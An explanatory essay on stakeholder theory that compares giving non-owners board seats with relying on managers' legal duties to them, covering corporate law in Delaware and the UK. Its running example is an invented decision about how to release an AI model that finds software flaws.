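# Direct representation and representation through managers: how people who do not own a company can have a voice in its decisions

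## What does it mean to represent people who do not own a company?

Stakeholder theory is the view, in management studies and business ethics, that the people who run a company should consider everyone it affects, not only its shareholders. Shareholders who dislike a decision can vote against the directors behind it, but employees, customers and people who live near the company's factory usually cannot. The theory includes two remedies. Under direct representation, the affected group chooses, and can replace, people who vote on the company's decisions. Under representation through managers, other people choose the directors and executives, but these managers should, or by law must, weigh the group's interests. The difference matters most when a company's product can harm people who never bought it, as the release of a powerful AI model may.

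### Who decides in an ordinary company

Company law arranges authority in three tiers: the general meeting of shareholders, the board of directors and the executive managers (Letza, Sun and Kirkbride, 2004, *Shareholding Versus Stakeholding*). Delaware is the usual example because most large American corporations are incorporated there (*The Shareholders vs. Stakeholders Debate*, MIT Sloan Management Review).

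A director is a member of the board, the body that manages the company's business or directs those who do. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, shareholders elect the directors, and the holders of a majority of the voting shares can remove any of them, with or without cause. But if a company splits its board into two or three classes whose terms end in different years, shareholders can remove a director only for cause, unless the charter (the company's founding document) provides otherwise.

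Directors do not have to own shares. They decide by a majority of those present, and each has one vote unless the charter gives some directors more or fewer. If all nine members of a board attend, it takes five votes to pass a decision. One director who represents employees can argue and can change the result of a close vote, but cannot pass or block anything alone.

The board hires and dismisses the executives, who handle most day-to-day business. Shareholders vote on some major transactions, such as mergers, but otherwise stay out of management. A law-school text on Open Casebook likewise says that shareholders do not run the business.

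Directors hold their power subject to fiduciary duties, which are legal duties to act loyally and carefully for someone else's benefit. In Delaware that someone is the corporation and its stockholders. *The Delaware Way*, an explainer on the state's own website, sets out the two duties:

- **Loyalty** requires directors to act in good faith for the corporation's best interests and to keep their private interests out of its decisions. They may not break the law to make a profit. Among the lawful and ethical courses open to them, they must consider which will turn out best for stockholders.
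- **Care** requires directors to inform themselves before they decide. They must read the material information critically, though they need not read everything.

Courts enforce these duties leniently. Under the business judgment rule, they do not second-guess directors who decide in good faith, on proper information and without a conflict of interest, even if the decision later proves foolish. Courts find a breach of the duty of care only when directors were grossly negligent, and a corporation's charter may exempt directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty. If most of the board has a personal interest in a deal, the rule may no longer protect the directors, and they generally have to show that the deal was entirely fair to the corporation.

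A director who votes to retrain redundant workers, or to spend nothing on them, can expect the courts to leave the decision alone so long as she can present it as good for the company. Directors therefore have a good deal of room to help people who do not own shares, but those people have very little assurance of help.

Many scholars think this is how it should be. Hansmann and Kraakman (2001), in *The End of History for Corporate Law*, accept that companies ought to serve society as a whole and that shareholders' interests deserve no extra weight. But they argue that managers who answer to shareholders alone will produce the most welfare overall, provided that other laws protect everyone else: labour and pension law for workers, product liability and safety rules for consumers, and environmental law for the public. Welsh, Spender and colleagues (2014), in *The end of the ‘End of History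 for Corporate Law’?*, reply that the theory poorly fits the changing reality of company law, citing among other things the continued importance of the stakeholder model. The argument also works only where contracts and regulations exist and cover the harm in question.

### Who counts as a stakeholder

In *Strategic Management*, the management scholar R. Edward Freeman (1984) gave the standard definition of a stakeholder in an organisation as "any group or individual who can affect or is affected by the achievement" of its objectives. No strategist can ignore groups that can affect the company. Freeman also included groups the company affects because he had seen groups with no influence over American firms gain it within twenty years, largely because the firms had ignored how their actions affected these groups.

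The definition is deliberately very wide and includes competitors, regulators and protest groups. In *Stockholders and Stakeholders*, Freeman and Reed (1983) had offered both this wide sense and a narrow one, which covered only those the organisation depends on to survive, such as employees, certain suppliers and key government agencies. They preferred the wide sense for strategy, because a hostile group that the company does not need can still wreck its plans.

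Neither version settles who deserves a vote. Freeman was writing for managers, and by "legitimate" he meant that stakeholders were worth a manager's time, whether or not their demands were reasonable. He set aside whether all of them have an equal claim on the company's resources. Showing that a stakeholder group should sit on the board takes a further argument, which Freeman did not make.

Shareholders are stakeholders too, but it is harder to represent non-owner stakeholders, whose claim does not rest on holding shares. *The Shareholders vs. Stakeholders Debate* gives a typical list of stakeholders: shareholders, employees, customers, suppliers and the local community. Letza and colleagues add creditors, government and the general public. These categories overlap, since one person may work for a company, buy its products and own some of its stock.

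In practice, these groups differ in the kind of power they hold, which Freeman and Reed sorted into three types. Shareholders have formal power because they can vote. Customers and suppliers have economic power because they can take their business elsewhere. Campaign groups have political power, which they use through legislatures and agencies. Freeman and Reed added that real cases can cross these categories, as when church groups buy shares in order to raise an issue at the annual meeting. In these terms, direct representation would give formal power to people who previously had only economic or political power, or none.

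### Two tests for telling the mechanisms apart

Almost every company now claims to listen to its stakeholders, so good intentions don't clearly separate direct representation from representation through managers. Political theory offers a sharper distinction, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* traces to Hanna Pitkin. Her 1967 book remains the common starting point. Pitkin divided the formal side of representation into authorisation, meaning how a representative comes to hold the post, and accountability, meaning whether the people represented can punish a representative who fails them. For a company, the corresponding questions are who chooses the people who decide and who can remove them.

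In direct representation, the affected group must be the answer to both questions. The best-known form is codetermination, employees' legal right to choose some members of the board. In representation through managers, the answer to both is somebody else, normally the shareholders, and the group relies on the managers' beliefs or legal duties. Freeman was already working with the sociologist William Evan on a strong version, in which management would be "a fiduciary relationship to stakeholders". A milder version exists in law as the public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns with other interests and a public purpose.

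*The Shareholders vs. Stakeholders Debate* describes a firm that has made goods for export in a small Midwestern town for more than thirty years and now finds it cheaper to have them made abroad. It sells nothing in the United States, so it has little reason to fear a backlash from customers. On the shareholder view, managers should close the plant and pay only what the law requires. On the stakeholder view, they should also help to retrain the workers and attract new industry to the town, even though the firm will never earn the money back. If the managers act on the stakeholder view, the workers benefit from representation through managers. But if the next chief executive disagrees with that view, the workers cannot vote anyone out. If they had seats on the board, they would have representatives they could vote out, though the rest of the board might outvote those representatives.

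Pitkin's two questions therefore establish who holds power, not how well anyone's interests are served. She used a separate concept, substantive representation, for whether a representative in fact acts for the good of the represented. A manager whom the workers did not choose may serve them better than a delegate whom they did, so only evidence about outcomes can show whether power benefits those who hold it.

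### Consultation and trustee bodies

Two common arrangements look like representation of outsiders and need placing by the same tests.

Consultation gives a group a voice but no vote. Freeman and Reed mention American public utilities that had used stakeholder advisory groups with some success when setting their rates. The members of such a group may speak freely, and the stakeholders they represent may even elect them, but other people choose those who make the decision. Consultation is therefore not direct representation, however frequent or courteous it is. It can still improve representation through managers, because managers cannot weigh interests they have never heard about.

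British practice mixes the categories. The UK Corporate Governance Code, in the wording that Euronext's *Irish code v UK code blacklined copy* (2024) reproduces, offers boards one or more of three ways to engage with the workforce. They can seat a director "appointed from the workforce", set up a formal advisory panel of employees, or designate a non-executive director (a board member outside the management team) to hear employees. The panel is a form of consultation. The designated director has a vote but is chosen by the usual electors. For the director from the workforce, "appointed from" does not necessarily mean "elected by". This director provides direct representation on a small scale if the employees choose her and can recall her, but not if the board picks her.

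The *UK Corporate Governance Code 2024* (2024), issued by the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the British regulator, and in force since January 2025, also asks boards to describe in the annual report how they took stakeholders' interests into account. The political theorist Jane Mansbridge, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes accountability as giving an explanation from accountability as facing a sanction. The annual report provides the first kind, but even this is not strictly required, because companies may depart from the code's provisions if they give meaningful reasons.

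A trustee body is a group, chosen neither by shareholders nor by those affected, that appoints directors for a stated purpose. It removes or reduces shareholders' control of the board, so directors can put the purpose ahead of returns without fear of losing their seats. But customers and neighbours still choose neither the trustees nor the directors. A trustee body is therefore a form of representation through managers, in which the managers answer at least partly to trustees rather than to shareholders.

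Dutch law, as Hansmann and Kraakman described it in 2001, came close to this model. The supervisory boards of larger domestic companies appointed their own members. Labour and shareholders could each object to an appointment, and a court then decided. Employees therefore had a partial say in appointments, which they would not have with a pure trustee body.

Delaware's statute allows all of these designs. A charter may give the holders of one share class, a category of shares with its own voting and economic rights, the power to elect one or more directors. Those directors may have extra votes, and only the holders of that class can vote to remove them without cause. A founder, a body of trustees, or an association that employees or customers control can hold such a class. If an association holds it, the employees or customers pass both tests even though they never invested for profit. A charter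 can also give some of the board's powers to people who are not on the board. In Delaware, getting the consent of whoever controls the charter is a bigger obstacle to direct representation than the law.

### An invented case: a model that finds software flaws

Suppose that a company has built an AI model that finds flaws in software. A defender can use it to find a weakness and repair it, and an attacker can use it to find the same weakness and break in. Shareholders elect the company's directors in the ordinary way, the directors appoint the chief executive, and nobody else has a vote. The company has three options:

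- **A:** release the model to everyone at once.
- **B:** release it first to users who pass a security vetting.
- **C:** hold it back.

Four groups have something at stake. The owners are the shareholders. The customers are businesses that would pay to use the model. The infrastructure operators run power grids, water systems and hospitals on old software that takes months to repair, and they buy nothing from the company. The small organisations are clinics, charities and town councils that want to use the model but have no security staff and would fail the vetting.

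| Group | A: release to all | B: vetted users first | C: hold back |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Owners | +10 | +6 | 0 |
| Customers | +6 | +3 | 0 |
| Infrastructure operators | −9 | +2 | 0 |
| Small organisations that would fail the vetting | −3 | −5 | 0 |

Each figure is a gain or loss compared with holding the model back, so every entry under C is zero. Owners and customers do best when the company sells widely and soon. The operators suffer under A because attackers get the model while the old systems are still vulnerable. Under B, vetted security teams find many of the flaws first, and the operators have time to repair them.

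The small organisations lose under both options, but they lose more under B, the vetted release. A general release exposes them to more attacks but lets them run the model on their own systems. Under a vetted release they cannot run it, and attackers can learn from each repair that a better-equipped user publishes what to look for in systems that have not been updated.

The numbers are illustrative and don't describe a real model or company. They are also based on the assumption that one point means the same to a shareholder as to a clinic, and they don't account for the number of people in each group.

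## Why does stakeholder theory offer two mechanisms?

The infrastructure operators in the invented case stand to lose nine points from a general release, and nobody who votes on the release is accountable to them. The company could let them choose a director, or it could require its existing directors to consider that loss. Stakeholder theorists have recommended each option at different times, and around 1990 the theory's best-known author recommended both together.

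### Better directors or a different board

The idea that outsiders might take part in a company's decisions is older than Freeman's 1984 book. Freeman and Reed trace the stakeholder concept to a 1963 Stanford Research Institute memorandum, which used it for groups whose support an organisation needs to survive. In Sweden, Eric Rhenman applied the concept to industrial democracy. In 1975 the American management scholar William Dill wrote that stakeholders were moving from influencing managers towards taking part in decisions.

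By the early 1980s, people who called for "corporate democracy" in America could mean at least three things: a larger role for government (perhaps with public officials on boards), directors who would speak for citizens, or more active shareholders. Freeman and Reed did not go as far as Dill. They preferred voluntary changes in how directors behave to legislation that changes the structure of the board.

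They admitted that they had not examined enough cases or gathered enough evidence to advise every company to invite stakeholders into its governance. Such advice was also risky because their wide definition of a stakeholder included hostile groups, and they thought that bringing a group in was not always the right strategy.

Freeman and Reed left the choice between the two mechanisms to the board. Directors would map each group's stake in the company and its power over the company, then use the map to judge when, and how much, a group had to take part in a decision. At the least, directors had to know how their decisions affected the most important groups. Freeman and Reed expected the pressure for compulsory participation to subside if boards negotiated with their critics.

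This is an argument from prudence. In a note, Freeman and Reed say that a company meets its obligations to shareholders in the long term only if it manages its stakeholders properly, so there is no need to appeal to altruism. That gives directors a good reason to listen to a power company that can lobby for a law against their product, but much less reason to listen to a village clinic that buys nothing and has no lobbyist.

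Freeman and Reed's own material also casts some doubt on whether directors would do the job. They describe Beatrice Foods, a Chicago conglomerate whose chief executives had long worked with hand-picked, compliant boards. They concede that boards in general were failing to convince other interested parties that they were good stewards, and blame much of this on a lack of systematic methods. But if directors are compliant because they owe their seats to the chief executive, a better way of mapping stakeholders won't help much.

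### Kantian capitalism

Freeman's work with William Evan was more radical. Their chapter *A Stakeholder Theory of the Modern Corporation* (1988), subtitled *Kantian Capitalism*, was unpublished until the philosophers Tom Beauchamp and Norman Bowie included it in their textbook *Ethical Theory and Business*, as Bowie recalls in *A Kantian Theory of Capitalism* (1998).

Immanuel Kant held that we must always treat people as ends and never merely as means. Evan and Freeman applied this to a company's stakeholders. They argued that a firm wrongs its workers or neighbours if it treats them merely as a means of raising shareholders' returns, because they have a right to help determine their own future.

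This changed who counts as a stakeholder. Freeman had written his 1984 definition for strategists. Evan and Freeman, in a remark that *Stakeholders and the Moral Responsibilities of Business* (1994) reproduces, instead describe stakeholders as those whom a corporation's actions benefit or harm, and whose rights those actions respect or violate. A group's power over the company therefore no longer affects whether it is a stakeholder.

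Evan and Freeman then set out two principles:

- **The principle of corporate legitimacy:** managers should run the company for the benefit of its customers, suppliers, owners, employees and local communities. These groups must also take part, "in some sense", in decisions that substantially affect their welfare.
- **The stakeholder fiduciary principle:** managers owe a fiduciary duty to stakeholders and must act as their agents. They must also protect the corporation itself, since every group has a long-term stake in its survival.

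The legitimacy principle leads to direct representation. Evan and Freeman proposed a board with representatives of all five groups and a "metaphysical director", who would look after the corporation as an entity separate from the groups. This director would help prevent any one group from enriching itself in ways that endanger the company's survival.

The fiduciary principle leads to representation through managers, because it specifies whose interests the people in charge must serve, whoever appointed them. Evan and Freeman wanted the board to combine both mechanisms. Each director would come from one group but owe a duty of care to all of them. A director chosen by the infrastructure operators would therefore have to consider how a vetted release affects clinics that can't pass the vetting.

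There is a good reason to combine seats for affected groups with a wider duty for directors. If directors had no duty beyond their own group, a majority of them could agree to push costs onto whichever group was left. Affected groups without seats would depend on directors chosen by others, even if those directors had the wider duty. The metaphysical director fits this combination less neatly because no affected group elects this person to speak for it. The role is closer to representation through managers, even though the director sits on a board of elected representatives.

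It is less clear that Kant's principle supports so much. *Stakeholders and the Moral Responsibilities of Business* compares Evan and Freeman's theory with what it calls "tinged" stockholder theories, in which managers work for shareholders but within moral limits. It concludes that the claims that set stakeholder theory apart from tinged theories lack adequate argument.

I think of a company that never deceives its customers, never poisons its neighbours and keeps its promises to its workers.

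It arguably uses none of them merely as means, yet it gives them neither a vote nor a fiduciary. To argue from respect to board seats, Evan and Freeman need a further premise about what respect requires, which the phrase "in some sense" leaves vague.

Freeman and Evan made the case again in economists' terms in *Corporate Governance: A Stakeholder Interpretation* (1990). They were responding to the economist Oliver Williamson, who had argued in 1984 that the board should mainly protect shareholders. He reasoned that workers, lenders and suppliers can write safeguards into their contracts and renegotiate when the contracts expire, while shareholders commit their money indefinitely and have no comparable protection.

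Freeman and Evan saw the company as a set of contracts among many parties, several of whom make commitments they can't easily take elsewhere. A worker may spend years learning machinery that only one firm uses, and a supplier may build a plant beside its only customer. If this exposure justifies a say in governance, shareholders are not the only ones who qualify. But neither side of this exchange offers much to people with no contract at all. The infrastructure operators in the invented case can't renegotiate anything with the company, because they never had an agreement with it.

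### How the vote dropped out of the theory

Jeffrey Moriarty, a philosopher at Bentley University, uses the term "stakeholder democracy" for the view in these early works that stakeholders should control the corporation democratically. In Social Science Space's interview *Stakeholder Democracy Over the Status Quo* (2012), he says he was surprised to find that early stakeholder theorists supported this view. He says their arguments for it were not good and that they eventually disavowed it.

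Part of the change was philosophical. Bowie says that Freeman's interest in pragmatism distanced him from Kant and took his work on stakeholders in another direction. Freeman came to describe stakeholder theory as a family of theories, each with its own "normative core", a moral view of how companies should be governed. *Interpretations of Stakeholder Theory*, a post on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, points out that any moral philosophy can serve as the core, and that even shareholder theory becomes a kind of stakeholder theory if directors have a moral obligation to shareholders. Stakeholder theory in this broad sense can't require Evan and Freeman's board, although some theories within it might.

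The theory's defenders also narrowed their claims in response to critics. Phillips, Freeman and Wicks (2003) wrote *What Stakeholder Theory Is Not* to clear away misinterpretations and give the theory a tighter technical meaning. One misinterpretation they listed was that the theory requires changes to the law. They still held that it matters who has input into a decision as well as who benefits from it, but input can mean no more than consultation.

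*Stakeholder Theory and "The Corporate Objective Revisited"* (Freeman, Wicks and Parmar, 2004) also focuses on what managers should do. It argues that maximising shareholder value is not a neutral goal, and that at its worst, pursuing it means using one group's claims as an excuse for violating the rights of others. Someone could accept all of this and still believe that shareholders alone should elect directors.

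Moriarty (2014) writes in *The Connection between Stakeholder Theory and Stakeholder Democracy* that, by this stage, stakeholder theorists were claiming that their theory did not require a change in corporate governance and that they were "agnostic" about the value of such a change. This was not a complete break with the past, since Phillips and Freeman reprinted the 1990 article as the second chapter of *Stakeholders*, a collection they edited.

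Agnosticism about which mechanism to use has practical advantages. Managers can adopt the theory without waiting for legislation, and its supporters don't have to explain how millions of customers would elect a director. But it leaves open what kind of participation would be enough, and why. Moriarty raises this question, noting that stakeholder theorists clearly reject the need for formal, binding elections.

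It also makes the theory's label less informative. The legal scholar Tallarita observes in the *Yale Journal on Regulation* that very different programmes, including the American senator Bernie Sanders's, now share the name "stakeholder governance". He thinks that arguing about a company's "purpose" has obscured the problem more than it has clarified it. Two people can agree that a company's purpose is to serve everyone it affects and still disagree about who should elect its board.

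### Moriarty's argument for giving stakeholders control

Moriarty thinks that the retreat was a mistake. He argues that stakeholder theorists should support giving all stakeholders control over the board, because of what they already believe about how companies should behave. The argument can be set out in five steps:

1. Managers should run a company in the interests of all its stakeholders.
2. Managers tend to serve the people who control the board.
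3. Shareholders control the board at present, so managers tend to favour shareholders.
4. If all stakeholder groups controlled the board, managers would be more likely to serve all of them.
5. People who want companies to serve all stakeholders should support the arrangement that makes this more likely.

It follows that stakeholder theorists should prefer stakeholder democracy to the status quo.

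Moriarty's argument relies on the claim that managers should serve everyone. Stakeholder theorists can't easily reject this claim, because it is their own. The argument has little force against people who don't accept stakeholder theory, such as Hansmann and Kraakman, who want managers to answer to shareholders alone.

The claim that managers serve whoever controls the board is empirical. The business judgment rule allows directors plenty of room to help other groups, but it doesn't give them a reason to. A director who wants to keep her seat does have a reason to please those who can remove her. However, managers also worry about losing customers, breaking the law and damaging their own reputations, so a group without votes may still have some influence over them.

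Moriarty compares stakeholder democracy only with the status quo, so the argument, even if sound, would not show that stakeholder democracy is better than stricter regulation, stronger contracts or a trustee body.

A reply to Moriarty objects that voting may harm the interests he wants to protect. A majority can override a minority, and representation often works badly and favours wealthy and well-organised interests. Majority votes can also produce paradoxes, such as a series of votes with no stable winner.

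This objection is aimed at the step from shared control to better treatment for every group. When several groups control a board together, none of them controls it alone. The invented case shows how much this matters. Suppose that each of the four groups elects one director, that each director votes for her own group's interests, and that the board must choose between a general release and a vetted one:

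| Group | General release | Vetted release | Vote |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Owners | +10 | +6 | General |
| Customers | +6 | +3 | General |
| Infrastructure operators | −9 | +2 | Vetted |
| Small organisations | −3 | −5 | General |
| **Total** | **+4** | **+6** | **General, 3–1** |

The operators have a seat on the board but still suffer the largest loss in the table. The small organisations lose less from a general release, so they vote against the operators. The board also chooses the option with the lower total, because the result depends on how many groups prefer each option, regardless of how much each group stands to gain or lose.

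The result depends on the question, though. If the choice were between a general release and no release, the operators and the small organisations would both vote against release. The vote would be tied at two each and the proposal would fail without a majority, so a seat that made no difference in the earlier vote would decide this one.

To defeat Moriarty's conclusion, the reply has to show that some groups would do worse than they do now, not just that they will lose votes. If shareholders alone chose the board and it followed their interests, it would also choose the general release, and the operators would lose the same nine points. The operators could end up worse off if a rich trade association captured the seats of several other groups, or if managers took the operators' defeat in a vote as proof that they had been heard and needed no further attention. Both are plausible, but they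 depend on how the elections work.

The reply therefore weakens Moriarty's case most for small, scattered groups, which struggle to organise and are easily outvoted, and less for employees, who are easy to identify, share a workplace and often already have a union.

### Does a company owe affected people a vote?

Moriarty values stakeholders' control because he expects it to make companies serve them better. If seats on the board made no difference to how companies treat people, he would lose his reason for supporting those seats.

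Another kind of argument for participation does not depend on results. Most people think citizens have a right to vote even if a panel of experts would govern them more competently. Someone could argue that people also have a right to a voice in a company whose decisions seriously affect their lives. Evan and Freeman's legitimacy principle is closer to this view, since it treats participation as a condition of the company's legitimacy, not only as a way to get better decisions.

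It is hard to decide who has the right to a vote. A company that cuts its prices may substantially affect its competitors' welfare, but few people would say it owes them a vote on its prices, so being affected can't be enough. A narrower rule might give a vote only to people whose safety or basic rights are at risk, which would favour the infrastructure operators over customers who only hope for a better product. But people would then have to agree on how serious the risk must be.

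They would also have to accept the result of a vote they lost. Bowie concedes that fair procedures work only if people with opposing moral views agree that settling the matter by a procedure is better than insisting that they are right. Some partisans in the abortion debate don't agree, and Bowie sees no solution. An operator who believes that a release will shut down hospitals may be similarly unwilling to accept losing a vote three to one.

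A rival view is that a company needs people's consent but not their participation. Employees accept a job, customers a price and suppliers an order, and each could have refused. If their agreement was free and informed, the company has arguably not used them merely as means, even though they have no part in running it.

This answer is reasonable for many of the people who deal with a company. It is weaker when they have no real alternative, as in a town with one large employer, or when they don't understand the risks they are accepting. It does not apply to people who never dealt with the company. In the invented case, customers consent by buying access to the model, but the infrastructure operators and most of the small organisations have not agreed to anything.

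Asking these outsiders for their actual consent would give each group a veto. The operators would refuse a general release, which would leave them nine points worse off, and the small organisations would refuse both kinds of release. The company would have to hold the model back, even though the vetted release has a positive total.

Hypothetical consent avoids the veto. The philosopher John Rawls asked what rules people would accept if they did not know their position in society. In the table, someone with an equal chance of belonging to any of the four groups could expect an average of 1 point from a general release, 1.5 from a vetted release and 0 from no release. She would choose the vetted release if she cared about the average, but she would hold the model back if she wanted to avoid the worst outcome, as Rawls thought people would when choosing the basic principles of a society.

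But nobody in this exercise asks the operators what they would accept. Someone at the company has to work that out, choose between these two ways of reasoning and estimate the losses. Hypothetical consent is therefore a method managers can use when they represent other people, and it does not settle who should choose the managers.

### A right to take part and a duty to serve

In *What's Wrong—and What's Right—with Stakeholder Management* (2006), the business ethicist John Boatright distinguished two claims that people in this debate tend to confuse. One is that stakeholders have a right to participate in decisions that affect them, and the other is that managers have a fiduciary duty to serve all stakeholders' interests.

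Neither claim implies the other. The trustees of a pension fund must serve its pensioners, who may have had no part in choosing them. A union, by contrast, takes part in setting its members' pay, but the employer's negotiators have no duty to put those members' interests first. Evan and Freeman's two principles therefore need separate defences. Even if managers ought to care about the infrastructure operators, it does not follow that the operators should elect a director, and even if they should elect one, the other directors may owe them nothing.

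Boatright also separated both claims from the idea that companies should benefit everyone involved in them. He accepted that idea but doubted that the best way to achieve it was to make it the managers' task. He thought that shareholder control, along with contracts and laws, served the other groups better than stakeholder theorists recognised. His position is close to Hansmann and Kraakman's and, like theirs, is weak on harms that no contract or law covers.

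Moriarty tries to connect two ideas that Boatright separated, arguing that the duty to serve all stakeholders supports giving them a vote. The argument depends on the factual claim that managers tend to serve the people who control the board. If managers can reliably serve people who have no power to remove them, stakeholder theorists can keep the duty without the vote.

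## Can managers represent people who cannot dismiss them?

Suppose the directors in the invented case want to take the infrastructure operators seriously, although the operators have no say over who sits on the board. The directors first have to find out what each kind of release would do to power grids and hospitals, then weigh that harm against what other groups gain or lose, choose an option, and answer to somebody for the choice. Even the laws written with non-owners in mind let directors weigh interests largely as they see fit, and give people like the operators almost no way to hold directors accountable.

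### What the law requires at each step

The rules depend on where and how a company is registered, and ordinary Delaware law is one set of them. More than thirty American states have constituency statutes, which permit directors to consider groups other than shareholders. In Britain, section 172 of the *Companies Act 2006* requires directors to have regard to several such groups. A company may also register in Delaware as a public benefit corporation (PBC), which falls under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter.

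| Law | Must directors consider other groups? | May they favour another group at shareholders' expense? | Can that group sue if they don't? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Delaware law | No | No | No |
| Constituency statutes | Usually no | Yes, on the usual reading | Generally no |
| UK section 172 | Yes | Only if the company has a purpose beyond benefiting shareholders | No |
| Delaware PBC statute | Yes | Yes | Only if it holds enough shares |

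At the learning stage, Delaware's duty of care does not require directors to ask the people a decision will hurt. British directors must do a little more. Under the government's explanatory notes to the *Companies Act 2006*, lip service to the listed interests is not enough, and directors will often need to take action. They still choose whom to consult. Baumfield (2016), in *Stakeholder Theory from a Management Perspective*, reviews methods that management scholars recommend, such as interviews, surveys and searches of public records, and stresses that managers should divide the groups finely. A water supplier, for instance, should separate households on modest incomes from farms and factories. In the invented case, a board that thought only of "the public" might never notice that clinics and power companies want different things from a release.

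The laws differ most at the weighing stage. In *Revlon* (1986), the Delaware Supreme Court accepted that directors facing a takeover may consider groups other than shareholders, but only if doing so has some "rationally related benefit accruing to the stockholders" (quoted in Bebchuk, Kastiel and Tallarita, *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain*, 2021). Directors can usually find such a benefit while the company carries on as before, but this is much harder once they have decided to sell it, because their job is then to get shareholders the best price.

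State legislatures passed constituency statutes largely in response to the hostile takeovers of the 1980s, after business leaders and trade unions lobbied for them together. Under Pennsylvania's 1990 statute, which is typical, directors "may" consider the effects of a decision on employees, suppliers, customers, creditors and communities, but do not have to. In Iowa, directors may conclude that such effects outweigh a financial benefit to shareholders. Nevada's statute explicitly lets directors decide how much weight to give each consideration. In Mississippi, New Mexico, Ohio and Wyoming, directors must consider shareholders' interests, but considering other groups' interests is optional.

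A committee of the American Bar Association urged a narrower reading, under which directors could help other groups only when shareholders also gained. Bebchuk and colleagues found that most scholars rejected this reading and that the few relevant court decisions did not adopt it. The narrow reading would also mean that unions and business leaders had fought hard for a power that directors already had.

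Under section 172, a director must act in the way he considers, in good faith, most likely to promote the company's success for the benefit of its members, meaning its shareholders. In doing so, he must take into account the long-term consequences of his decisions, the interests of employees, relations with suppliers and customers, the company's reputation, and its effect on the community and the environment. This approach is officially called "enlightened shareholder value".

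In the invented case, a general release gives the owners ten points and a vetted one gives them six. The directors of an ordinary British company could not choose the vetted release simply because it leaves the operators eleven points better off. They could choose it if they expected lawsuits, lost customers or new regulation after a general release to take more than four points from the owners. The operators' protection then depends on how much the company would lose if they were harmed.

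PBC directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the specific public benefit named in the charter. Operators who buy nothing from the company are among those affected. But the Delaware Code does not specify how much weight each gets, and under it directors owe affected people no duty on account of their interests. Directors fulfill their duties when balancing them if their decision is informed and disinterested and a person of sound judgment could approve it.

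The remaining question is who can hold directors accountable. A British director owes the duty under section 172 to the company, so the right to sue over a breach belongs to the company, according to Southgate's *Company law and corporate governance*, a guide for the law firm Russell-Cooke. According to the explanatory notes, a director who acted in good faith is not liable for skipping a step that would not have changed the decision. Georgia's constituency statute explicitly states that it gives directors discretion and gives no group a right to be considered.

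A PBC must report to its stockholders at least every two years on how it has served the public benefit and the people it affects. The board sets the objectives and the standards for measuring them. The company doesn't have to publish the report or have an outsider check it, unless its charter or bylaws require this.

To sue a PBC's directors for failing to balance, plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of its shares. If the company is listed on a national exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough when that is less than 2%. For an unlisted company worth $10 billion, the threshold is about $200 million. A trade association of power companies could afford to buy $2 million of shares in a listed company and bring a case, but the clinics could not. Hardly anyone except the unlisted company's investors could meet its threshold.

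### The board as a neutral arbiter

In *A Team Production Theory of Corporate Law* (1999), Margaret Blair and Lynn Stout argued that the board of a large public company is better understood as an arbiter among everyone who has invested in the company than as a body that answers only to shareholders. On this view, it makes sense to expect directors to look after people who aren't shareholders.

Their theory starts from a problem that arises whenever people produce something together. Suppose engineers write a company's software, a lender finances its data centre, and shareholders put up the rest of the money. Nobody can tell afterwards how much of the profit each contributed. If they fix their shares in advance, each has a reason to slack, since the others will bear most of the loss. If they leave the division until later, they will waste effort fighting over it, and those who have committed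 the most will be easy to pressure into accepting a smaller share.

In Blair and Stout's solution, all the contributors give up control to a board that none of them commands. Directors act as "mediating hierarchs", who coordinate the team, divide what it produces and settle its disputes. They have to treat each member well enough that the team stays together, but they need not maximise any one member's return.

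The theory needs an explanation of why directors would be fair. Blair and Stout pointed out that the duty of loyalty stops directors from taking the proceeds for themselves, which removes one reason to cheat the team. They also relied on reputation and norms of trust, and they thought that scattered shareholders had little real control over a large company's board. This last point is weaker where a few large investors hold much of the stock or directors' own wealth is in the company's shares.

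The theory also gives little reason to expect the board to look after people outside the team. Employees can resign and customers can stop buying, so a board that wants to hold the coalition together must keep them reasonably content. The infrastructure operators have contributed nothing they could withdraw. In the invented case, owners and customers together gain sixteen points from a general release. An impartial arbiter could divide those points to satisfy every contributor, and the operators would still lose nine.

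### Loyalty to several parties

Under Evan and Freeman's fiduciary principle, managers would represent such outsiders too, because they would be the agents of everyone with a stake. The philosopher Kenneth Goodpaster saw a paradox in this. As Baumfield quotes him, it seems "essential, yet in some ways illegitimate" to guide corporate decisions by duties owed to many groups. It seems essential because a company that considers only the groups with power over it will ignore people it can hurt with impunity. But shareholders entrusted their money to managers on the understanding that the managers would work for them, which makes duties to other groups seem illegitimate.

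Goodpaster tried to solve this problem by distinguishing two kinds of duty. Managers owe shareholders a fiduciary duty, and they owe everyone else the ordinary moral duties that people owe one another, such as not to deceive or injure them. Shareholders can't excuse managers from these moral duties, since nobody can authorise an agent to do what would be wrong to do oneself. On this view, the operators can object to a general release even if the managers are not their fiduciaries. They need only show that the release would wrong them, which is easier if the company knowingly exposes a hospital to attack than if it merely sells a useful tool that criminals may abuse.

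Alexei Marcoux (2003) made a stronger argument about loyalty in *A Fiduciary Argument Against Stakeholder Theory*. A fiduciary must put the beneficiary's interests first, as a lawyer does for a client, and the same lawyer can't do this for both sides in a divorce. Likewise, a manager who owes that kind of loyalty to owners, customers and neighbours can't give it to any of them. Marcoux also argued that shareholders have a special claim to this loyalty because managers control their property and know far more about it than they do.

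Trust law provides a partial answer. A trustee may manage a fund that pays an income to a widow for life and then passes to her children. Investments that pay a high income favour the widow, while those that grow in value favour the children, but the trustee owes duties to both and must treat them impartially. Trustees routinely manage this divided loyalty, so it can't be incoherent. But the trust deed names the beneficiaries and sets out what each is to receive, and any of them can take the trustee to court. The infrastructure operators have no such document, and their directors can reasonably disagree about whether clinics, hospital patients or rival software companies count as beneficiaries.

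Freeman himself replied that stakeholders' interests are joint. He thought that when they seem to conflict, managers should rethink the problem until they find an option that serves everyone better, although he admitted that some trade-offs are inevitable. The vetted release looks like this kind of solution, since it helps the operators and the owners still gain. It makes the small organisations worse off, but the company could perhaps address that by running the model on their systems for them. Freeman's approach is useful for designing options, but it gives a board no guidance once it has run out of better ones.

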